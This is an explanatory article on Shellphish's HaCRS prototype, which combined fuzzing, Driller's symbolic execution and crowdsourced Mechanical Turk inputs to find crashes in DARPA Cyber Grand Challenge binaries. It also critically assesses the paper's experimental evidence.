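# HaCRS: Shellphish's research on human help for automated bug-finding systems

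## Why did fully automated bug-finders get stuck on programs that people find easy?

HaCRS (human-assisted cyber reasoning system) is a research prototype that looks for security flaws in software and gives people small tasks when its own methods stop making progress. It came out of Shellphish, a hacking team that computer science professor Giovanni Vigna founded at the University of California, Santa Barbara in 2005 to enter hacking contests with graduate students. Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues presented the system in *Rise of the HaCRS* at a computer security conference in Dallas in 2017. They built it on Mechanical Phish, an earlier Shellphish program that worked without human help, and their argument for adding people starts with where that program got stuck.

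### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Mechanical Phish is a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that works without human direction to find vulnerabilities (bugs an attacker can use), prove each one is real by exploiting it, and patch it. Shellphish wrote it for the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a contest between such systems run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. More than a hundred teams signed up, and seven competed for almost $4 million in prizes at the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

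DARPA borrowed the format from capture the flag, a contest in which teams of hackers defend identical copies of some software while breaking into their opponents' copies. In DARPA's version, no hackers could take part. The team's account, Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), treats this rule as the point of the contest, because it forced every team to turn its techniques of attack and defence into algorithms. Once the final began, nobody could touch a machine, even to fix a fault. UC Santa Barbara's *Cyber-Gladiators* describes team members in the hall guessing whether a dip in their hardware's temperature meant that something had stalled.

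The machines received only binaries (compiled programs without their source code). DARPA simplified the task by having the programs run on DECREE, a purpose-built operating system with seven system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system), compared with more than 300 in Linux. But the programs themselves could be as complicated as their authors liked, ranging from text-based games to web servers. Each contained at least one deliberate vulnerability.

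Mechanical Phish came third with 254,452 points and won $750,000. ForAllSecure's Mayhem won with 270,042, and TECHx's Xandra scored 262,036. These placings are a poor guide to how well the machines found bugs, because the scoring gave heavy weight to keeping programs running. Shellphish recalculated the scores in Phrack and found that an entrant that connected and then did nothing would have scored 255,678, slightly more than Mechanical Phish. Shellphish had chosen to patch everything it could, and each patch took a program offline for a round. Its system did better in attack than any other, exploiting 15 programs compared with Mayhem's 11.

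The seven finalists together exploited 20 programs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues give the total number of programs as 82 in their introduction and 87 in their background section. The first figure is probably right, since Phrack also gives 82 "challenge sets" (a few of which contain several binaries). On either count, the finalists exploited about a quarter of the programs.

The limits of automated analysis only partly explain this low share, although the HaCRS paper treats it as a sign of them. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries but turned just 15 into exploits. One stray line of code had switched off its attacks on challenges with several binaries, and scheduling faults that the team never fully traced caused further losses. The 2018 paper *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues) adds that the system's exploit-writer had a fixed stock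 of techniques and could not go back and arrange a program's memory before setting off a bug, as a human attacker would. Much of the shortfall therefore came after the bug-finding had succeeded. But roughly half the programs never yielded a usable crash, and these are the ones relevant to HaCRS.

### Fuzzing

Mechanical Phish looked for crashes mainly by fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs until one makes it crash. Its fuzzer was American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), an off-the-shelf tool that every finalist used.

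AFL starts from one or more test cases, called seeds. A test case is one complete input, such as everything a user might type in a session. AFL randomly changes a seed, runs the program on the result, and records which jumps the run makes from one block of code to another. If the run makes a jump that no earlier run made, AFL keeps the altered input and later alters it too. Otherwise, it discards the input. It saves inputs that cause crashes separately for the exploit-writer. By repeating this at high speed, AFL builds up a collection of inputs that reach further and further into the program, without needing a description of valid input.

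Shellphish (2016) used toy programs in slides for a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference to show where random guessing works and where it fails. The first program reads a number and prints "You win!" if the number is between 10 and 99. Random guesses of 1, 593, 183, 4 and 498 lose, and then 42 wins. The second program requires a number whose square is 152,399,025. Only 12,345 works, so random guessing can fail more or less forever. Near misses don't help, because 12,344 sends the program down the same branch as 57, and AFL therefore has no basis for favoring one over the other.

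Since each change is small, a lot depends on the seed. AFL can vary the input at every step the seed reaches, so a seed that gets through a login and three menus gives it much more to work with than one the program rejects at the first prompt. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues note that good seeds are hard to make and that people normally supply them. Mechanical Phish had nobody to supply any, so it began with a single input, the word "fuzz", which is meaningless to a program that expects a chess move or a database command.

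During the final, Mechanical Phish had one other source of seeds, the network traffic from the organisers' routine checks that each program still worked. These checks used the programs properly and often deeply, so their traffic makes excellent seeds. Because of another scheduling bug, Mechanical Phish analysed the traffic for only the first 15 of 95 rounds.

### Driller

AFL eventually stops finding new jumps, usually because random changes cannot satisfy a strict condition that the program places on its input. Mechanical Phish monitored AFL's measures of progress and, when they levelled off, started Driller, a component that Shellphish had developed for the contest's qualifying round and published as research in 2016.

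Driller uses symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as a set of unknowns, as in algebra, instead of particular values. It collects the conditions those unknowns must meet for the program to follow a given path, and a constraint solver then finds an input that meets them. For example, one of the team's toy programs requires a number that is at least 10 and divisible by 1,337. A fuzzer could take a long time to find one, while a solver returns 1,337 straight away.

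Symbolic execution soon becomes unmanageable on large programs because each branch can double the number of paths to consider. Driller avoids this by following only the paths that AFL has already found. It traces the program's run on one of AFL's test cases and checks at each branch whether the side not taken would lead to a jump that no test case has made. If so, Driller keeps the conditions that led up to that branch, reverses the condition at the branch itself, and passes them all to the solver. Any solution becomes a new test case, which goes back to AFL for further mutation.

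This method works well when a program compares its input with a fixed value. In Shellphish's example, AFL gets no further than inputs such as "X" and "Y" because the program runs the rest of its code only after a check for the text "CGC_MAGIC". The condition at that branch contains the required text, so the solver can produce it directly. AFL then resumes from the new input and produces variations such as "CGC_MAGICY", which explore the code after the check. The same procedure works for passwords and file-format markers.

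### Where Driller fails

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe three limits of Driller in the 2017 paper. They base their argument on Driller's design and do not count how often each limit stopped it in practice.

One reason is that the conditions along a path can become so complicated that the solver never finishes. The program may still be easy to use. A few keystrokes may set off a lot of arithmetic, but a person can choose different keystrokes without solving any of it.

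Another difficulty comes from the conditions that Driller carries over from earlier in the run. The paper's example is atoi, a standard routine for turning typed text into a number. It reads the characters one at a time. If the character is a digit, it multiplies the running total by ten and adds the digit; if not, it stops. Each test is a branch, so each adds a condition to the path.

Suppose the program that requires a multiple of 1,337 reads its number in this way, and AFL has so far kept the input 42. Driller's trace records that the first two characters are digits and the third is not. The program tests for divisibility after those checks. To reverse the result of that test while keeping everything before it, the solver would need a two-digit multiple of 1,337 that is 10 or greater. None exists, so the solver correctly reports that its problem has no solution, even though 1337 is a valid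 input to the program. If AFL had kept a four-digit number such as 5930, the same step would have worked. A person doesn't have this problem, because they can type a number of a different length.

Driller's remaining limit is that it has no representation of what a program is for, although it can redirect the program's control flow, the order in which its instructions run. The HaCRS paper's example is the difference between winning and losing a game. Winning may give access to whole areas of code, and a human player will try to win without being told to.

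Driller often can't reverse a game's check for victory the way it reverses the check for "CGC_MAGIC". When it traces a lost game as far as the victory check, the conditions it has gathered describe that game move by move. To reverse the last condition, it would need a won game that passes through all the same branches as the lost one, and often no such game exists. Winning requires changing several earlier moves together, each in answer to the opponent's replies. The same inflexibility blocked the two-digit number, but here it affects a whole game, and no single condition contains the answer as the check for the fixed text did.

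One of the contest's programs plays tic-tac-toe, printing the moves but not the board, which makes the game harder. It crashes if someone plays at least one round and then types "START OVER" at the menu. In Shellphish's later experiments, neither AFL nor Driller ever won a round or found the crash. Shellphish's explanation is that the program requires each move in a particular format, which the tools could not produce enough times in a row. So the example is not a very clean illustration of tools failing because they don't understand what a program means. It does show that a game most children could play requires a fuzzer to meet a long series of exact conditions.

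### People and machine at DEF CON

The idea that people might fill these gaps came from a second contest, held in the days after the CGC final. DEF CON's capture-the-flag tournament, long a contest for human teams, adopted the CGC's format and DECREE programs that year so that the winning machine, Mayhem, could play. Mayhem came last of the fifteen teams, although the organisers, LegitBS, reported in *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) that it pulled ahead of human teams many times during the contest.

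Shellphish was the only team to have qualified for both events. Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Merge Human and Computer Cyber Defenders*, a report on a DARPA programme that the episode later inspired, explains that no rule barred machines from the human contest. The team therefore added Mechanical Phish to its roster. The machine recorded what team members typed while they explored a target program and used those sessions as seeds, in effect replacing the word "fuzz".

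Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report in their 2018 article that human inputs often took the system deep into a program, where it found vulnerabilities it could not have found unaided. They credit Mechanical Phish, working from human input, with more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found.

Very little evidence supports this striking figure. The article gives no total and does not name the programs. The slides from 7 August, while the conference was still on, say that the machine "assisted with 5 exploits" and list "Human exploration -> CRS exploitation" among the successes, but they also report incompatible interfaces and brittle software. The slides count exploits and the article counts vulnerabilities, so neither can be used to check the other. Both accounts come from the team, and neither compares the machine's results with what it would have found on the same programs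 from its default seed. Shellphish finished tenth of fifteen, but where it would have finished without its machine is unknown.

There is even less record of the code. The team's public code page, Shellphish's *Mechanical Phish*, lists a component named "manual-interaction" and describes it as "fledgling" and "written under fire at DEFCON", so it was evidently improvised. Neither the component index in the system's documentation, Shellphish's *The Mechanical Phish*, nor the long list of released software in Phrack includes it.

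The DEF CON episode is an anecdote from people with a stake in the result, but it is believable. The fuzzer did better with good seeds, as the design of AFL and Driller would lead one to expect. The people supplying those seeds were experienced hackers who had built the machine. When Shellphish proposed to put the machine in charge and make people its assistants, it was still unknown whether someone without such training could do the same job.

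## How does HaCRS divide the work between people and machine?

Security analysts have long used automated tools, but the analyst usually decides what to run and how to interpret the results. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues called this "tool-assisted human-centered" analysis. They proposed replacing it with "human-assisted tool-centered" analysis, in which a program runs the whole search for bugs and gives people small tasks that it does badly.

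The Shellphish researchers compare the change to the assembly line, which let groups of fairly unskilled workers build cars, a job previously done by trained engineers. People who can analyse binaries are rare and expensive, whereas almost anyone who has used a computer has practice getting software to do things. The project was the last part of lead author Shoshitaishvili's doctoral work. *Building a Base for Cyber-autonomy* describes its aim as bringing people back without losing automation's main advantage over manual analysis, its ability to scale.

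Unlike a car factory, HaCRS cannot specify exactly what each worker should produce. If it could specify the input it needs, it would not need a person. It can only check afterwards whether an input was useful.

### Three roles

To define which work goes to people, HaCRS borrows a scheme from research on human-based computation, in which programs assign some of their steps to people. In this scheme, an organization agent tracks progress and creates tasks, an innovation agent carries them out, and a selection agent collects the results and decides which are valid. In the Manhattan Project, for example, the leading scientists set the calculations, human "computers" worked them out, and the scientists checked the answers.

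A three-letter code records who fills each role, in that order, with H for a human and C for a computer. Ordinary fuzzing is HCH, and the paper's example is the discovery of Stagefright, a vulnerability in Android's multimedia library. An analyst gave AFL some seeds and started it, AFL found bugs, and the analyst collected and fixed them so that the next run could reach deeper ones. The analyst found many serious bugs by repeating this cycle, and the library eventually needed a complete rewrite.

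The Cyber Grand Challenge required CCC, with no people in any role. A typical job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, is CHC, since software posts the task and processes the answers. HaCRS is C(H|C)C, meaning that either a person or a program can fill the middle role, and programs fill the other two.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues keep people out of the two outer roles so that the system can scale. Those roles involve deciding what to run next and judging every result, for every program under analysis, so a person in either one would slow the whole system down. People in the middle role don't cause delays, because if nobody takes a job, HaCRS carries on without help, as Mechanical Phish did, and finds fewer bugs. The researchers contrast this with earlier projects that turned image labelling or software verification into games. Those projects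 could do only as much as their players did, because no automated system was working on the same problem.

Automated selection also means that workers don't have to be trustworthy, an advantage that gets little attention in the paper. HaCRS runs each input and measures what code the input reaches, so a careless attempt costs a small payment at most.

### One tasklet from start to finish

Each job in HaCRS, called a tasklet, consists of one program and a request for particular information about it. The researchers had several kinds in mind but built only one, in which a person supplies a new input. The August 2017 preprint by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues labels parts of the screen as belonging to "seeding", "drilling" and "seeking" tasklets, but the published version drops these names.

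When the automated search gets stuck on a program, HaCRS creates a tasklet and sends it out through the Human-Automation Link (HAL), the interface between the system and its helpers. It posts tasklets for untrained helpers on Mechanical Turk, so the research team doesn't have to find someone who is free.

The worker sees instructions, a description of the program and a numbered set of recorded sessions, with input and output in different colours. For the contest's programs, each program's authors wrote the description, which is four or five sentences long. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate the screen with a mock-up for a game of rock-paper-scissors. In the sample session, the game shows PAPER, the player types PAPER, and the result is a tie. The game then shows ROCK, and the player types SCISSORS and loses. Anyone who knows rock-paper-scissors can see how to win.

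Some of these recordings come from earlier workers and others from the machine, whose inputs are often unreadable because AFL and Driller don't favor printable characters unless the program requires them. HaCRS therefore runs their inputs through afl-tmin, a utility that comes with AFL. The utility removes characters that make no difference and replaces as many of the rest as it can with printable ones, while checking that the input still exercises the same code. Shellphish reports very good results on programs with a text interface.

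The worker then uses the program through a terminal on the same screen and tries to make it do something that no earlier test case has made it do. HaCRS measures success in control-flow transitions, the jumps between blocks of code that AFL also counts. The instructions use the phrase "triggering functionality" instead. In the mock-up, the score of 223 out of 1,225 meets the minimum goal, and the worker can earn bonuses for reaching ten more functions or making the game print particular messages.

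Workers can press a button marked SUBMIT when they finish or GIVE UP when they are stuck, according to the slides for Shoshitaishvili and colleagues' conference talk. If they press neither, the job ends at a time limit. Some tasklets are impossible because the only code left to reach may be dead code that no input can trigger. In the experiments, a tasklet cost between $1 and $4, depending on how long the program had been in the system, plus a bonus of two cents for each extra percentage point of transitions.

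HaCRS passes the new input to AFL and Driller, and other workers can view and edit it. The machine's variations on it can appear as examples in later tasklets, where another worker may improve on them. Workers therefore don't have to find a bug, or even know what one is. If someone wins a game, AFL can start from the winning session and vary whatever comes after the win.

### Aids in the interface

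Shellphish drew up a table of the concepts that computers and untrained people can understand. It judged that computers can handle symbolic equations, maps of a program's control flow, execution paths and text, but not meaning. Untrained people can handle text and meaning, but not the other three. Because text is the only concept they share, HaCRS has to turn the results of its program analysis into something a person can read on the screen. With these aids, workers supplied roughly two to three times as many test cases.

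HaCRS helps workers with awkward input formats. It traces how a program reads its test cases to determine whether the data must follow a particular layout. It can then show the layout to the worker or convert what the worker types. The prototype mostly used this for programs that separate fields with unusual characters. It could be extended to more elaborate formats, but the programs in the study did not require that.

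Another aid is a list of messages that the program can print but hasn't yet printed in any test case. To make it, HaCRS searches the binary for fixed pieces of text and traces which functions receive them. Text passed to a printing function is a possible output, while text passed to a comparison function is probably something the program expects a user to type. A binary may contain its own copies of these functions without their names, so HaCRS identifies them using Mechanical Phish's method of running functions on prepared tests.

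The list gives workers goals they can understand, such as reaching "YOU WIN!!!" in a game, whereas a fuzzer can't use the message's meaning. In the mock-up, the worker has earned the bonus for this message but not the one for "INVALID", which presumably requires an unrecognised move.

HaCRS also colours the characters in earlier inputs. Characters get similar colours if the program places a similar number of conditions on them, using similar operations. The colours help a worker tell a command from a number, because a routine such as atoi tests digits in a characteristic way. The worker can see the difference in colour without knowing anything about atoi.

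### Symbolic tokens

The most elaborate aid suggests replacements for parts of an earlier input. HaCRS traces a test case symbolically, as Driller does, and records the conditions that the program places on each byte. It groups neighbouring bytes with similar conditions, measuring similarity the same way as for the colours. Each group is a "symbolic token", a stretch of input that the program seems to process as a unit. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the five letters of PAPER would probably form one token.

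For each token, HaCRS goes back to the point in the run where the program first placed a condition on that token. It discards the conditions it has gathered and spends 30 seconds exploring the paths from there. A constraint solver then turns the conditions on each path into a different value for the token.

HaCRS compares these values with strings that the program probably expects as user input. If a value matches the beginning of one of those strings, HaCRS shows the worker the whole string as an "educated guess". For instance, if the search got only as far as "LI", HaCRS could still suggest LIZARD. The mock-up offers ROCK, SCISSORS, LIZARD and SPOCK; the last two are moves from an extended version of the game. HaCRS lists the solver's raw values separately as "brute-force guesses", which are "~~~!@" and "0000" in the mock-up.

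A token search differs from Driller because it discards the earlier conditions. Driller could not get from 42 to a four-digit multiple of 1,337, but a token search would go back to before the program read the first digit, so it could also try longer numbers.

However, a new value may no longer fit the rest of the input. For example, if HaCRS replaces one command with another, the text that follows may still be the arguments for the old command. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain that tokens are therefore seldom usable as complete test cases and serve mainly as inspiration for a person, who can work out what else has to change. When a token does work as a complete test case, HaCRS passes it to Driller without human help.

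The authors say that this is true of their own mock-up, so it illustrates what tokens look like better than it illustrates why people have to interpret them. But it shows how the two kinds of knowledge can combine. The worker has found a hidden message by typing "0000", a brute-force guess that nobody would think to try from knowing the rules of rock-paper-scissors. The worker has then answered PAPER with SCISSORS and won. The word SCISSORS is in the list of guesses, but the worker has to know that scissors beat paper.

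### Extensions the authors did not build

HaCRS pays workers for the new code that their own inputs reach. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues point out that this ignores what the machine does with an input afterwards. An input may reach a lot of code without helping AFL get any further, or reach little and still give it an excellent starting point. They suggest paying for the coverage of every test case derived from a worker's input. A worker could then spend a few minutes on one program, move on to a second, and come back later to see whether the machine had made progress with the first. The researchers did not work out the details, and such a scheme would have to divide the credit when several workers had edited the same input.

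Shellphish also wanted to use people with different skills. Emails from workers who ran into technical problems suggested that the more technically minded ones got frustrated and gave up sooner, perhaps because the instructions were too simple for them. A later version could give experts a different interface, perhaps showing program paths and symbolic conditions. HaCRS would then need to plan how to allocate limited skilled people, time and money, which no cyber reasoning system had seriously attempted.

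Other proposals would bring people into more stages of the work. A fuzzer can produce too many test cases as well as too few, and people might help choose which ones deserve attention. Experts could also take crashes that the machine failed to exploit and alter the inputs to gain more control over the program's memory. The HaCRS paper justifies this by saying that Mechanical Phish failed to turn almost 80% of its crashes into exploits in the contest. The counts in Phrack imply a failure rate closer to 65%. Where software faults caused the failures, the obvious remedy was to fix the software.

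The case for human help is stronger in patching. Mechanical Phish could not work out a bug's underlying cause, so it applied general protections across large parts of a program, including code that had no bugs. According to Phrack, it produced patches for 78 of the final's 82 challenge sets and later withdrew 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it perform too poorly. A person who understood the bug could help the machine make a smaller change, or could reject a bad patch before it went into use.

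HaCRS lastly proposes letting people advise on strategy, and gives Shellphish's own decision to patch everything as an example. Shellphish had considered four policies: never patch, patch when an opponent exploits a program, patch after attacking a program, or always patch. It chose the last because it expected machines to exploit about 70% of the programs. They exploited far fewer, so most of the patches guarded against attacks that didn't happen.

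Shellphish later recalculated its score under other policies. If it had never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each program only after attacking it, it would have scored 271,506, more than the winner's 270,042. The reasoning is that if one machine can exploit a program, its rivals probably can too. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues repeat the figure in their 2018 article, where they call the policy "patch-if-exploited".

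The simulated victory is narrow, at 1,464 points or about half a percent. The simulation assumes that the patches would have performed just as they did in the real final, and Phrack calls the exercise "fantasy", since every team could imagine a better game. The contest's measurements were also fairly rough. Teams received different availability scores for programs that nobody had yet had a chance to patch, with a gap of 1.6 percentage points between the luckiest team and the unluckiest, Shellphish.

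This is a slightly odd argument for human advice, because people made the original mistake. A few hours before the final, team members chose to patch everything, partly because their patches seemed to be working well. Human advice would have helped only if someone had watched the early rounds, noticed how few programs the machines were exploiting, and changed the policy, which the contest's rules did not allow.

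## How much did untrained helpers add, and how strong is the evidence?

Shellphish compared HaCRS with its automated parts alone on programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge to see how many more programs it could crash when people helped.

### The experiment

DARPA produced 250 programs during the contest. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues used the 85 that a person could operate by typing readable text. They selected these programs automatically by checking the sample inputs that came with each program for unprintable characters.

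One of the researchers then rated each program on two qualities. The first was semantic complexity, the team's term for how far a program's actions make sense in terms of a purpose. A move in a chess game makes sense in this way, but one step of a compression algorithm doesn't. The second was whether a user needs computing knowledge, as with a database or a programming language interpreter. The researcher rated 76 programs high in semantic complexity and nine low.

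The untrained helpers were 183 workers on Mechanical Turk. They needed no computing knowledge, but Shellphish accepted only workers with a success rate above 95%. Together they completed 802 tasklets and produced 21,268 distinct test cases, for about $1,100. Shellphish also recruited five "semi-experts", who knew programming but not program analysis or security, and gave them a random sample of 23 programs.

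Each configuration of the system ran for eight hours. The fuzzer had four processor cores, and Driller had two more in the configurations that included it.

### Results

| Configuration | Programs crashed (of 85) | Median code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained workers alone | 0 | 47.19% |
| Fuzzing alone | 28 | 42.87% |
| Fuzzing with Driller | 36 | 44.91% |
| Fuzzing with people in place of Driller | 48 | 52.38% |
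| Fuzzing with Driller and people | 56 | 53.45% |

Adding people to the fuzzer and Driller raised the number of crashed programs from 36 to 56, or about 55%. Working alone, the untrained workers reached more code than the fuzzer and Driller together, but they didn't crash anything. This is presumably because people mostly use a program as its author intended, and it takes a fuzzer to try the odd variations that break it.

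People added 20 programs and Driller added eight, whether or not the other was also in use, so the two kinds of help seem to have overlapped very little. People helped more than Driller, even though the configuration with people in place of Driller had two fewer processor cores.

The gain was uneven across the kinds of program:

| Semantic complexity | Computing expertise needed | Programs | Crashed by fuzzing with Driller | Crashed with people in place of Driller | Crashed with both |
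|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 40 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| High | High | 36 | 17 | 24 | 28 |
| Low | Low | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | High | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

All 20 extra programs were high in semantic complexity. This only weakly supports Shoshitaishvili and colleagues' prediction that people would do best on such programs, because Driller and the fuzzer had already crashed five of the nine low-complexity programs, leaving only four for people to add. If the 20 had been drawn at random from the programs that were still uncrashed, there would be roughly a one in nine chance that they included none of those four.

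People did worse than Driller on the five programs that had low semantic complexity and required expertise. With people in place of Driller, the system crashed one of these programs and covered 17.46% of the code, the same as the fuzzer alone. With Driller, it crashed three and covered 41.88%. The workers did try, supplying a median of 297 test cases per program when they worked alone, nearly twice as many as for any other group of programs.

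Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain that the workers could not understand the concepts these programs used. Another possible explanation is that all five programs convert typed text into raw binary data, which makes them awkward for anyone to operate by hand.

### Tic-tac-toe and pizza

In the tic-tac-toe program, NRFIN_00005, people and the machine together found a bug that neither had found alone. The fuzzer and Driller never won a round or found the "START OVER" crash. The workers learned the required format for moves from the program's prompts, quickly won their first round, and typed "PLAY AGAIN", which is harmless. HaCRS then took one of the winning sessions, replaced "PLAY AGAIN" with "START OVER", and immediately crashed the program.

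The workers contributed a long run of valid moves, and the machine contributed a command that they had no reason to choose.

In this account, the tools never won a round, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write elsewhere that automation had reached all of this program's functionality and that people were needed only to use it in the right way. It is unclear how the tools could have reached all of it without winning a round.

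At least one automated system could also handle the program. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's results page for it, *Qualifier Challenge*, lists the maximum score of 4.0 for ForAllSecure's machine in the contest's qualifying round and zero for Shellphish's. The score reflects defence as well as attack, so it doesn't prove that ForAllSecure's machine found this crash. But the gap suggests that some of what people added in the experiment made up for weaknesses in Shellphish's own tools.

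People reached more code than the automated tools in KPRCA_00052, for example, which simulates a pizza-ordering menu. The customer has to choose a crust, then a cheese, then toppings. The automated tools covered 19% of the program's code and the workers covered 52%. The researchers attribute the difference to the need to understand how a pizza is made. That may be true, but a person could also get through the menu by reading and answering each prompt. Either way, the fuzzer has to make several suitable choices in the right order before it can reach most of the program.

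### Who supplied the help

The 183 workers contributed very unequally. The most productive worker completed 67 tasklets on 48 programs and contributed to 28 crashes, including eight that automation alone did not find. The average worker completed 4.5 tasklets and contributed to 0.1 crashes that automation alone did not find. If those eight crashes were in eight of the 20 extra programs, one person contributed to 40% of the gain, though other workers may have contributed to the same crashes. Another group of 183 people might not include anyone as productive.

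It is also uncertain how untrained the workers were. Mechanical Turk workers did not need to know any computer science, but some may have known it anyway. The paper describes them as "overwhelmingly likely" to have no training in security or program analysis, but does not report checking this.

The two- to threefold increase in test cases from the interface's aids comes from a separate test, in which workers used the system first without the aids and then with them. For each program, HaCRS sent out tasklets until nobody could reach new code, for at most an hour. The number of test cases about doubled on programs of high semantic complexity and nearly tripled on the others. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues found that workers quickly guessed how to use the semantically complex programs but struggled with the rest, where extra information helped more.

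This is good evidence that the aids helped people keep going. It is less clear how much they helped find bugs, because the researchers did not report crashes or coverage for this test. The threefold figure also comes from a group of at most ten programs.

The five semi-experts made almost no difference to the overall results. When they joined the untrained workers, with the automated tools switched off, median coverage stayed at 47.19%. They did crash one program without automation, CROMU_00021, a simple calculator that can store variables. It crashes if someone creates a variable with a blank name.

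Shoshitaishvili and colleagues give two explanations for the semi-experts' small effect. One is scale, since five people can't add much to the work of 183, and a median over all 85 programs hardly moves when only 23 of them get extra attention. The other is that an interface simplified for beginners may have held the semi-experts back, which the team's conference slides also suggest, with a question mark. It is also possible that programming knowledge doesn't help much with this task. The experiment can't distinguish among these explanations, since the semi-experts supplied only 115 test cases, about five for each program they saw.

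The semi-experts' involvement makes it slightly less clear how much untrained helpers added. The paper credits "non-expert human assistance" for the rise from 36 to 56 programs in its introduction, but according to the caption of its results table, the full system also included semi-experts. They probably account for very little of the gain, though the calculator could be one of the 20 additional programs.

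### Could the gain be luck?

A fuzzer changes inputs at random, so two runs on the same program can produce very different results. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report a single set of results for each configuration and mention no repeated runs or significance tests.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) that comparing two fuzzers on a single run each can pick the wrong winner. They tested AFL against a modified version called AFLFast. On one program, a single run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single run of AFLFast found around 800, but the medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

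Klees and colleagues recommend repeated runs with a statistical test, a variety of seeds, and at least 24 hours per run. Run length matters because fuzzers can be slow to get started. On another program, AFL had typically found nothing after 13 hours but had found 39 crashing inputs after 24. HaCRS ran for only eight hours, so the automated tools might have crashed some of the 20 extra programs with more time.

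This guidance appeared a year after the HaCRS paper, which was fairly typical of its time. Of the 32 papers that Klees and colleagues examined, 17, including the original Driller paper, did not report the number of runs. Practice has been slow to improve. In *SoK* (2024), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues reviewed 150 later fuzzing papers and found that 63% used no statistical test. They ask for at least ten runs. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) follows the stricter standard of 30 runs of 24 hours each.

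In HaCRS's results for both groups of programs with high semantic complexity, median coverage was slightly lower when people and Driller both assisted the fuzzer than when only people did (48.98% against 49.70%, and 59.68% against 60.45%). Adding a tool should not reduce coverage, so differences of about one percentage point are probably random variation.

The gain of 20 programs is much harder to explain by luck, because it comes from 85 programs rather than one. If people made no difference, a program that crashed in only one of the two configurations, with people or without them, would be equally likely to have crashed in either. The totals of 36 and 56 aren't enough to tell how many programs crashed in both. In the case least favourable to HaCRS, 7 did, which leaves 49 that crashed only with people and 29 only without them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of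 the time. The real overlap was almost certainly larger, since both configurations used the same fuzzer, and that would make chance even less likely as an explanation.

This calculation treats the 85 programs as independent, but they aren't entirely, since three of them, for example, are diving logs with identical descriptions. It also gives little information about the size of the gain, which could have been noticeably more or less than 20 in another run. Differences of one or two programs within a group could easily be due to chance.

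### What the experiment measured

The 56 "bugs" the paper reports are programs that crashed at least once, and one program can contain several bugs. The archive page for the tic-tac-toe game, for example, lists two types of vulnerability, and HaCRS would have got the same credit for finding one as for finding both. A crash also doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the bug.

Counting crashed programs does avoid the worse mistake of counting crashing inputs that look different from one another, as many researchers do. Many such inputs can trigger the same bug and inflate the count. Klees and colleagues traced more than 57,000 of them to just nine bugs.

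People also had information that the fuzzer lacked, including program descriptions and recordings of earlier sessions. The experiment therefore compared the machine alone with the machine plus people and documentation. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues point out that real software has manuals, which helpers could read in the same way. This is a fair defence of the setup's realism, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the descriptions. That question matters more now that later systems can read such text without a person.

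DARPA had also supplied high-quality test cases for every program, but the researchers used them only to choose the 85 programs. If they had also run the fuzzer with these test cases as seeds, they could have compared the Mechanical Turk workers' inputs with other good seeds.

To save money, Shellphish stored the workers' answers and reused them whenever the interface was the same, including when it reran experiments during development. When HaCRS created a tasklet that an earlier experiment had already sent out, it first checked whether any stored answer reached new code and paid for a new attempt only if none did.

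This has two consequences that the paper does not discuss. The configurations with people were not independent, because one lucky input could have helped in all of them. A stored answer is also available immediately, whereas a live worker has to find the job and do it. The results may therefore overstate what HaCRS could do in its first eight hours with a new program.

One researcher rated the programs' semantic complexity, counting borderline cases as complex. The researcher made the ratings before the experiments, except those for programs the team had used while developing the system. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues admit that the process was subjective and suggest that workers could rate the programs instead. They did not pursue this because the ratings only help to interpret the results and are not part of the system.

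Some of the ratings look inconsistent. The tic-tac-toe game that hides its board has a high rating, but two other text games that hide their grids have low ones. Many of the high ratings come with the comment that the program "allows for human intuition", which is close to assuming what the experiment was supposed to test.

Finally, the programs were small and artificial. Klees and colleagues report that programs from the contest's qualifying round averaged 1,774 lines of code, and warn that good results on them may not carry over to real software. They still considered the collection useful because its bugs are known in advance. By 2024, Schloegel and colleagues were describing the collection as "widely considered outdated and inadequate".

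HaCRS's selection was narrower still, since it left out the 165 programs that people could not easily operate. The 55% gain would probably have been smaller across all 250. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention a US government research programme that developed ways to turn software into games, which might let people help with more programs. However, they note that such conversions usually lose the meaningful hints that made people useful.

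### Differences from the preprint

The August 2017 preprint by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues has the same results table as the published paper but describes the experiment differently in several places.

| | Preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to workers | About $2,000 | About $1,100 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | Just over 300 | 183 |
| Semi-experts | Five undergraduates | Five professionals |
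| Low-complexity programs | 10 | 9 |

The published version explains the change in cost, but not the lower number of workers or the new description of the semi-experts. Mechanical Turk collects payment for every job in advance and refunds it for jobs that nobody completes, and the researchers had forgotten to subtract the refunds. The acknowledgements in the published version list five semi-expert volunteers, two of them graduate students, so "professionals" is a loose description.

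The preprint's list of programs includes NRFIN_00071, a low-complexity program, where the published paper has CROMU_00019, a text game with a high rating. The figures in the results table are the same in both versions, so at least one of the lists probably doesn't match the data. The published version also omits the preprint's statement that a university ethics board approved the work with human helpers.

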